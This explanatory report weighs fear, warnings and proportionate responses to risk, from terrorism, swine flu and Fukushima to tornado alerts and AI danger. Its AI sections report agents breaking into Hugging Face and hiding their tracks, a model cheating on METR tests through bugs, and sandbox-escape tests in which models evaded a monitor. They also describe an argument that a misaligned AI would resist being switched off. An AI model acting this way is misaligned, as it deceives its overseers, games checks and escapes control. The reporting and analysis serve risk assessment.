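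Fear did less harm in Spain. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Avoiding a frightening risk causes deaths only if people replace it with something more dangerous. Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards did not switch to driving because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

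### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most cases were mild, though one or two recruits died, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. But the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, it had spread from person to person, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. President Gerald Ford accepted a recommendation to vaccinate the whole country.

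Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the officials behind the programme, describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Sencer lost his job as head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) soon after the programme ended. Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The CDC's system for monitoring side effects found what looked like too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. In December, with no sign of the virus spreading, officials stopped the vaccinations, and the pandemic never came. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases. Later research on the link has been inconsistent.

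Sencer and Millar defend the decision, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The costs partly support their argument. The budget was $137 million, or less than $500 million at 2006 prices. Suppose the full cost, including side effects, was $1 billion in today's money, a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, and the vaccine would have saved half of them. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.4%. Most experts thought a pandemic could come at any time.

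This calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, but one member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine and stockpile it. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who produced the virus strain for the vaccine, writes in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he insisted on immediate vaccination. He and the CDC's leaders had a serious reason, since flu might spread faster than health workers could give injections. But by the time vaccination began in October, about eight months had passed without an outbreak anywhere else. Making the vaccine was probably proportionate, but injecting 45 million people before the virus reappeared is harder to justify.

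It is unclear how much fear contributed to the swine flu vaccination programme. The CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but a health department official then invoked 1918 in a memo to the White House. The programme also gradually damaged the health authorities' credibility, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review that the new health secretary ordered. Sencer and Millar blame part of this damage on Ford's personal involvement, which made a medical decision look political.

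### Nuclear closures after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. The government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. More than 1,700 people in the prefecture later died from indirect effects of the disaster, mainly the stresses of life as evacuees, according to *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk*. One projection puts the eventual deaths from radiation at 130. *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified* concludes that disrupted medical care killed far more elderly evacuees than radiation would have. The evacuation may still have been right for others, because nobody knew at first how much radiation would escape.

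Within 14 months Japan had also shut down all its other reactors. Power companies burned more imported fuel and raised their prices, by as little as 10% in regions that had hardly used nuclear power and by almost 40% in some that had depended on it. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these differences to estimate how higher prices affected deaths in 21 cities. People used less electricity, especially for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The higher prices caused an estimated 1,280 or more extra deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, extrapolates this to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

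*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) examines the government's campaigns to save electricity, which asked people to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans instead. It compares regions with different savings targets, which ranged from zero to 15% in 2011. Deaths rose more in regions with higher targets, particularly on very hot days, for a total of about 7,710 early deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues had found no such effect in summer. He and Tanaka think this is because the earlier study looked only at prices, which explain just 10–30% of the fall in electricity use. The two estimates should not be added together, because they overlap where regions that relied heavily on nuclear power had both larger price rises and higher targets, as they tended to.

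The 2019 version of the price study concluded that the shutdown "caused more harm than good" because it killed more people than the accident. The revised version omits that sentence but keeps the comparison. Closing reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused. Suppose another accident like Fukushima would cause about 1,830 deaths, counting both the indirect deaths and the projected radiation deaths. Even on the lower estimate, the closures caused about 1,125 deaths a year, so they would have had to prevent one such accident every 20 months to save lives overall. The result might have been different for a much worse accident near Tokyo. Closing reactors for a few months to inspect them was a reasonable precaution, but keeping nearly all of them shut for years looks like an overreaction, at least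 if one counts only deaths.

Germany had no accident but closed almost half its reactors at once and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. A 2019 draft of the paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and one version of that draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), counted 1,100 excess deaths a year. The later estimate is much lower, but even at €3 billion a year, the closures were worth their cost only if they removed a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing €300 billion. That would be one such accident a century in Germany alone, while the whole world, with more than 400 reactors, has had two accidents on the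 scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in about seventy years. Fear was not the only motive for the closures, since many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades and an earlier government had already planned to phase it out.

### When frightened people do nothing

In a 1953 experiment, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students mildly, moderately or very frightening talks about tooth decay. The students who heard the most frightening talk changed their tooth-cleaning habits the least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. People may stop paying attention, attack whoever is warning them, or forget the message and play down the danger.

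The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation in 1992, the extended parallel process model. According to the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry at the messenger. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* traces the distinction between controlling danger and controlling fear to an older theory.

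A smoker who has tried to quit five times may respond to a picture of a diseased lung by no longer looking at the packet, because the picture makes the threat vivid without making it any easier to quit. If the packet also gave the phone number of an effective clinic, the smoker might call.

Most of the evidence is more favourable to frightening messages than this suggests. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of those who didn't. Messages that also told people how to protect themselves worked better, as Witte would predict, but those without such advice still had a positive effect. The team found no conditions in which fear appeals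 generally backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* adds that fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommend something people have to keep doing.

The dispute continues partly because researchers often measure what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in it a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the psychologist Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, a conclusion that drew many objections. Individual messages can also backfire, as in an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and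 colleagues where pictures of sick children strengthened people's false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Fear seems to paralyze people sometimes, but not usually. Someone issuing a warning should say what people can do about the danger, but has little reason to withhold the warning just because it is frightening.

### Mass panic is rare

Officials sometimes also hold back warnings because they expect crowds to lose control. The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed decades of disaster research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people rarely lose control and usually help one another, including strangers, even when they are terrified. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues found the same in accounts they collected from survivors of the 2005 bombings on London's transport system, who described far more helping than selfishness. People do die in crushes, but often because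 too many are trying to get through too few exits and those at the back can't see what is happening at the front.

Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials who fear public panic may cause harm themselves, for example by withholding information. During the Fukushima disaster, the authorities waited over a week to publish a government computer system's predictions of where the wind would carry the radiation. Some people from the town of Namie fled to a district directly in its path. An adviser to the prime minister later said that officials had held back data for fear of causing panic. Fear of panic also made British ministers too reassuring about BSE.

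This research mostly concerns sudden physical danger, so it doesn't show that the public never overreacts. The Americans who drove instead of flying were calm and polite, but they misjudged which option was safer. More information would probably have helped them.

### The alarm about AI in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, Coxon accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI that improves itself (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies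 are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Company leaders joined in within days. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay about "serious" risks, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk repeated an old warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The experts who spoke to ABC News for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought existential risk got more attention than its likelihood justified, because shortages of chips and good data limit how far AI can improve itself. Das was more worried that AI would help someone make a biological weapon.

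Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI then objected to apocalyptic rhetoric about AI risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, who also works for Google DeepMind, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or unimportant. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. The article quotes none of the three as calling the risk small. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further, putting the chance that the world will end in 2030 at 0% and calling scaremongering irresponsible, according to Chen (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

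Frightening language isn't panic if the evidence supports it, as when a doctor tells a patient that a tumour may be fatal. Coxon said that some AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That is worth knowing, but other people need the developers' reasons to judge whether the belief is sound. Huang's 0% needs reasons even more, because it leaves no room for being wrong. Das gave a reason that people can check by watching whether AI keeps improving while chips remain scarce.

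### The case for halting AI development

After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The argument for such proposals does not depend on fear, though critics often call them panic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a strong version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI until its behaviour looks right instead of writing its goals directly, so they can't tell from that behaviour what it will pursue when it becomes more capable. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would have reasons to take resources from people and to resist being switched off. Engineers normally learn from failures, but there might be nobody left to learn from this one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that governments should agree to stop development until someone knows how to build such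 a system safely.

A recent incident gives this argument some support. ABC News reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. The incident shows that agents can pursue an aim that nobody gave them and hide it, but not how often released models would do this, because the testers had deliberately removed safeguards.

Whether a halt to AI development is proportionate depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a ten-year halt would lead to 60 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would be expected to prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a halt would cut that probability by a fifth would expect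 it to save 400 million lives if they put the probability at 25%, but only 16 million if they put it at 1%.

A halt is clearly proportionate on the first person's estimates but not on the second's. The forecasting tournament's superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38%, should oppose this halt even if it removed the whole risk. The tournament's AI experts, who put the risk at 3%, should support it if it removed more than a quarter of the risk. These figures leave out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for a halt. The figures also count an old person who gains a few years the same as a child who dies in a catastrophe, which makes the halt look worse than it is.

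Supporters also point out that governments can end an unnecessary halt, while nobody can reverse extinction. That is a good reason to accept a halt on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would require. It is not decisive, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible.

The other dispute is whether a halt would work. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so governments could plausibly count chips and inspect the places that use them. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less hardware, so governments would have to tighten any limit on computing power every year or restrict research as well. If only some countries stopped, the others could carry on, perhaps with less care. Even if everyone stopped for ten years, the danger would be the same when they started again unless they had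 learned how to make AI safe in the meantime. Supporters of a halt need a view on these problems, though opponents who think the risk is high still need another way to reduce it.

### Whether alarm about AI leads to action

There is very little direct evidence on whether alarm about AI mobilises people or discourages them. The survey at the Harvard book event measured what people believed, not what they did. Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. Coxon's posts reached a huge number of people, and at least one senator promised a bill soon afterwards, but Sanders had already been calling for regulation. We don't know how many of the other people who saw the posts did anything.

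Research on health warnings is only a rough guide to warnings about AI. A person can get a vaccine in an afternoon but can affect AI policy only by persuading others, so many people may feel that nothing they do will help. Legislators and employees of AI companies can do more, so a frightening message may work better on them. Under Witte's model, the messages least likely to work would be ones like that of an engineer who left Google DeepMind in July and said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's destruction. If Tannenbaum and colleagues' results apply to warnings about AI, even a message like that would probably be weak rather than harmful.

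Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read a warning about AI, the same warning with a specific request (such as contacting their representative about a particular bill), or neither. They could then count how many people in each group contacted their representative, and check again some months later.

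## When a warning sign should change the response

People willing to act on a warning still have to decide whether it is strong enough. Users of weather forecasts face this problem because a forecast of frost or ice may be wrong, and protecting a crop or a road costs money every time. Meteorologists have studied these choices since the 1920s, and the rule they use also applies to other dangers.

### The cost-loss rule

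Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the standard model. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against a danger, such as ice on a road. If they don't pay and the ice forms, they suffer a loss L. Protecting costs C whatever happens. If the probability of ice is p, not protecting costs pL on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio, the same kind of threshold used earlier to decide whether to buy the $5 billion safeguard. Real ratios tend to be low. Richardson cites studies that put them at 0.02–0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, so a council should grit when the chance of ice is above one in eight. On nights when the chance is one in five, four out of five trips will turn out to be unnecessary, but gritting still saves money overall.

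Protection often works only partly. If it prevents a fraction e of the loss, it is worth buying when

p > C/(eL).

If gritting prevents only half the loss from ice, the council's threshold for gritting doubles to a one-in-four chance of ice. If gritting prevents less than an eighth of the loss, it isn't worth the money even when ice is certain.

The rule gives the lowest average cost over many decisions. It assumes that people can put a number on every consequence and don't mind risk itself. A loss that would bankrupt a company hurts it more than the dollar figure suggests, so the company should use a larger L and act at a lower probability.

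### How far a sign should move the probability

The rule needs a probability, and a warning sign changes it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 2% chance that a dam is failing. In such dams, water seeping through the wall often carries soil and turns cloudy. The inspectors know that this happens in 60% of failing dams and in 10% of sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a dam with cloudy water is failing:

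(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 10.9%.

If the water is clear, the chance falls to

(0.40 × 0.02) / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.008 / 0.890 ≈ 0.9%.

Repairing the dam costs $5 million and prevents a failure that would cost $100 million, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%. The owner should repair the dam if the water is cloudy, but not if it is clear.

Most of these repairs will be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 such dams, 12 failing ones and 98 sound ones will have cloudy water, so 89% of the alarms are false. Checking the water still lowers the owner's expected cost. Without the check, the owner would repair nothing and expect to lose $2 million per dam. The check reduces that to $1.35 million, with $550,000 going to repairs and $800,000 to the failures it misses.

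The strength of a warning sign depends on how much more often it appears in dangerous cases than in safe ones. Cloudy water is six times as common in failing dams as in sound ones, so it raises the odds of failure from 1:49 to 6:49, or a 10.9% chance. If a survey then finds that the top of the dam has shifted, which is also six times as common in failing dams, the odds rise to 36:49, or a 42% chance. This assumes that neither sign changes the likelihood of the other, among failing dams or among sound ones. But if the inspectors instead send the same cloudy water to a second laboratory, the result adds nothing and the chance stays at 10.9%, just as ten newspaper reports of the same leaked memo count as only one sign.

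People tend to ask how often a sign comes before disaster and forget to ask how often it appears when nothing is wrong. The second rate can change the decision. If cloudy water occurred in 30% of sound dams instead of 10%, it would raise the chance of failure only to 3.9%, and the owner shouldn't pay for the repair. For a danger that has never happened, nobody can measure either rate by counting cases, so an analyst should try several values for each and see whether the decision changes.

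### Where to set the alarm

The inspectors also have to choose how cloudy the water must be before it counts as a warning sign. Suppose a more sensitive test would flag 90% of failing dams and 30% of sound ones, catching more failures but raising many more false alarms. Among the dams that only the sensitive test flags, the chance of failure is 3%. These extra alarms are worth acting on if the cost-loss ratio is below 3%, as it would be if a failure cost $400 million, but not if the ratio is 5%.

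A false alarm wastes the cost of protection, C, while a missed alarm costs L − C more than protecting would have, where L is the loss from the disaster. The larger L is compared with C, the more false alarms people should accept to avoid missing a disaster. Because this ratio differs between users, no single alarm level suits everybody. Richardson tested a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead and found that it helped only users whose cost-loss ratios (C/L) were between about 0.2 and 0.6. When forecasters gave a probability instead, each user could act at their own threshold, and the forecasts helped a much wider range of users.

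In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They estimate that sending six villagers up the hill for an hour costs $60, and that a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, so on this reading the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

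If false alarms make people less willing to respond, forecasters should wait for a higher probability before they issue a warning. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the compliance rate equals the probability at which warnings are issued, so a 30% threshold gets 30% compliance. When protection is cheap, the best threshold is then about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold hardly reduces losses, because these people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur.

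### Whether people stop listening

Roulston and Smith had to assume how people react to false alarms, but researchers have since tried to measure it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants decided whether to salt icy roads, some with advice from a computer. When 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms instead of 64%, people trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it. The effect was moderate, and lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance.

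About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so the effects of false alarms can be studied outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29%.

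For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done during a recent tornado warning. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or do anything else to protect themselves. But they didn't rate false alarms as more common than other participants did. Nearly two thirds of all participants rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

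Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern US and found no link between a county's actual rate of false alarms and whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

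The conflict may come partly from the data. Counties in the later survey had received only about 13 tornado warnings each in five years, too few to measure their false alarm rates well, which could hide a real effect. The survey also relied on people's memories of what they had done. Simmons and Sutter used death counts, which are more reliable, but could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than in the fable. If so, a threshold of 58% is too high for a danger that is easy to protect against.

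American forecasters have become more reluctant to issue tornado warnings. According to Lim and colleagues, false alarms have become less common since 2012, but forecasters also miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Alabama forecaster James Spann, who has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that the change should make little difference to deaths, because fewer false alarms prevent about as many deaths as shorter notice causes.

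People can also tire of accurate alarms. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study reactions to more than 3,000 air raid alerts. In the first months of the war, people moved quickly when an alert sounded, but by July to September 2022 they moved much less. The phones' altitude hardly changed, so people weren't going underground instead. The response faded even where alerts had been more accurate, and it was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alerts.

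Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's responses to the alerts prevented 35–45% of civilian casualties, and that 8–15% of the casualties in the later months would not have happened if people had kept responding as they did at first. The response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent a special nationwide warning. This suggests officials can regain people's attention, though perhaps not many times. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends being open with the public to reduce scepticism. That may help with tornadoes, since about a third of Trainor and colleagues' participants took "false alarm" to mean a warning that forecasters had no good reason to issue.

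### Lead time and the value of waiting

A sign is useful only if it comes early enough. If the water turns cloudy ten days before a dam fails and repairs take a month, the sign comes too late for repairs but in time to evacuate the town below. When the lead time varies, a slow response gives only partial protection because it sometimes finishes too late. If the owner could finish the $5 million repair in time in only 60% of cases, the threshold for starting it rises from 5% to 8.3%. The owner can lower the threshold again with preparations that speed up the repair, such as storing materials at the site. The 1976 proposal to make and stockpile the swine flu vaccine would have shortened the response in the same way.

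When people can either act now or wait for a warning sign, the choice should depend partly on what they can't undo. Inspectors put an older dam's chance of failure at 10%, which already justifies a $5 million repair. But the owner could wait a month for the water test and repair the dam only if it doesn't pass. Waiting has an expected cost of $4.75 million, slightly less than repairing now, because the dam passes in 85% of cases and the owner doesn't pay for the repair. This assumes that the dam will last the month. If one in ten dam failures would happen before the result arrives, the expected cost of waiting rises to $5.32 million, and the owner should repair the dam now.

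Because the owner can't recover money spent on a repair, there is reason to wait for a test that might show the repair isn't needed. But irreversible harm may occur before the result arrives, which is a reason to act sooner. A temporary measure can address both concerns. If the owner could prevent an early failure by lowering the water for a month at a cost of $100,000, the total would be $4.85 million, less than the cost of repairing immediately or waiting without protection.

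### Yudkowsky's "no fire alarm" argument

Waiting for a warning sign also works only if people recognise it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no sign of AGI's approach will persuade everyone before AGI exists.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish, rather than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but people who hear it know that everyone else has heard it too, so they can leave without embarrassment.

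Even leading experts may not see a technological breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that breakthroughs depend on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how far off they are by how difficult the work feels with current tools. At one conference, after a panel of AI experts had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two gave tentative answers.

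Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for a clear sign before working on safety will keep saying "later". He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. If making AI safe takes decades, even a clear sign five years before AGI would come too late.

Events since 2017 mostly support the prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI has now achieved them without any general agreement that AGI is near. The page also suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand what it would mean. AI reached that standard in July 2025, but in September 2026 experts still disagreed sharply about the danger.

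But Yudkowsky's argument is about agreement, which the cost-loss rule does not require. A government whose threshold is 5% can act on a disputed sign that raises its own estimate from 2% to 10.9%. Yudkowsky also picked historical examples of forecasters who were wrong, and he concedes that other people correctly said flight was decades away. His examples show that an expert's feeling that AGI is far off is weak evidence, but they do not show that AGI is close.

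One commenter on the essay said that people obey fire alarms partly because their schools drilled them to. If so, governments and companies might be able to create an alarm by agreeing in advance what a warning sign will mean and how they will respond. Some AI companies have tried to do this. Another commenter suggested asking anyone who proposes an alarm how much warning it would give.

### Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries

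People who want to agree on signs in advance need a way to choose them. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose looking for advances that many other advances depend on. They call these signs canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Researchers choose an event to watch for and ask experts what stands in its way. They should ask people about what they know, so a machine learning researcher would describe the limits of current methods and a psychologist would name human abilities that machines lack. Each obstacle becomes a milestone.
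2. The experts draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would make progress on B possible.
3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that AI must pass before it can reach an important later milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience and found three candidate warning signs. The first was flexible memory, which they thought would let AI keep learning and revise old interpretations as new information came in. The second was the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions. The third was the ability to represent information as separate parts and recombine them, which they thought grammar and mathematical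 reasoning depend on.

The example only illustrates the method, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves instead of having a group of experts argue over it. It also shows that a canary is hard to define precisely. People could disagree for years about whether an AI has flexible memory, so the experts would also have to choose a test and a passing score.

If a milestone is a true bottleneck, meaning AI must pass it before becoming dangerous, then by Bayes' rule AI that hasn't passed it is not yet dangerous. Passing it may be much weaker evidence of danger, because AI could stall at the next milestone. And if AI can become dangerous by a route that the experts left out, it could be dangerous without ever passing the milestone.

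Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the map will be uncertain and need revision. They would accept some false positives, since watching an unimportant milestone does less harm than missing an important one. They also warn that a good map of what AI still lacks could help developers build it faster. The most serious limitation is that passing one milestone could lead to the next ones so quickly that nobody has time to respond, and the arrows on the map don't show how long each step takes. The experts could estimate these times too. They could then favor a less reliable sign that comes two years ahead over a better one that comes two weeks ahead.

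### Matching each measure to its own threshold

People often look for a single trigger, a point at which everyone stops watching and acts. They can usually do better with several measures that start at different probabilities. Suppose the owner of the first dam cannot buy complete protection with one repair but can take three measures, each on top of the one before:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the $100 million loss it prevents | Worthwhile above |
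|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the water slightly lower | $0.5 million | 30% | 1.7% |
| Reinforce the wall | $5 million | a further 50% | 10% |
| Empty the reservoir | $8 million | the last 20% | 40% |

At the initial 2% chance of failure, the owner should keep the water slightly lower. If the seepage is clear, the chance falls to 0.9% and the owner can let the water rise again. If the seepage is cloudy, the chance rises to 10.9%, which is enough to justify reinforcing the wall. A second independent warning sign raises it to 42%, enough to justify emptying the reservoir.

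An owner who had to take all three measures or none would need a probability above 13.5% to justify taking all three. With one sign, that owner would do nothing and face an expected loss of $10.9 million. An owner who takes only the first two measures spends $5.5 million and faces a remaining expected loss of about $2.2 million, for a total of about $7.7 million.

Graded measures also make mistakes smaller. If the estimate is slightly wrong, the owner takes one step too many or too few instead of wrongly doing everything or nothing. A false alarm that costs $500,000 is easier to forgive than one that costs $13.5 million, so the owner will probably be more willing to act on the next weak sign. And when a great deal depends on one trigger, anyone who would lose money from a response has a strong reason to argue that the evidence hasn't quite reached it. Weather services already use two levels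 for tornadoes. They issue a watch when a tornado is possible and people should be ready, and a warning when people should take shelter.

Graded responses can fail when officials keep taking the cheapest step because it lets them say they have acted. They can also fail when the danger grows faster than people can move from one step to the next. If a dam can collapse within days of the first cloudy water, the owner has no time to reinforce the wall. The owner should instead compare the cost of emptying the reservoir at the first sign with the 70% of the loss that lowering the water doesn't prevent. Emptying it is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is at least 11.4%. At 10.9%, the owner would keep the water low and accept most of the risk, although reinforcing the wall would have been worthwhile with more time.

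## Which warning signs of AI danger are watched, and how reliable they are

The dam inspectors in the previous section knew how often cloudy water appears in failing dams and in sound ones. Nobody has such figures for the warning signs of AI danger, because AI has never caused a catastrophe. The signs people watch are how fast AI is improving, whether it can do dangerous things, how it behaves in tests, what goes wrong in practice and what experts expect. Each of these can mislead, and some are becoming less reliable as AI models improve.

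### Capability trends

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Within a week, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress.

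The index measures general ability, which isn't the same as danger. A model can gain points by improving at either school mathematics or finding flaws in software, though the second is far more useful to an attacker.

METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the best model at the time managed tasks of about an hour. Some estimates have since passed 16 hours, but the World Internet Conference repeats METR's warning that estimates above that length are highly uncertain, probably because few of the test tasks are that long.

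How useful a 50% success rate is also depends on the user. An agent that fails at half its tasks may be of little use to a bank but quite useful to a hacker, who can keep trying until one attack works.

Cheating can distort the measurements too. According to the trade news site Forkast, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. The model's cheating included exploiting bugs in the test. METR concluded that none of its capability figures for the model was robust. Counting a task as a success when the model cheated makes the estimate of its ability too high, but counting it as a failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have managed the task honestly.

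### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some tests check directly for abilities that could do great harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, including what they can do in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. AI companies run similar tests on their own models.

The World Internet Conference reports that models with network access and explicit instructions have carried out multi-step attacks on simulated networks that had no active defenders, but could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. In more recent tests, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng on 3 December 2026, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) while a monitoring program checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos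 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

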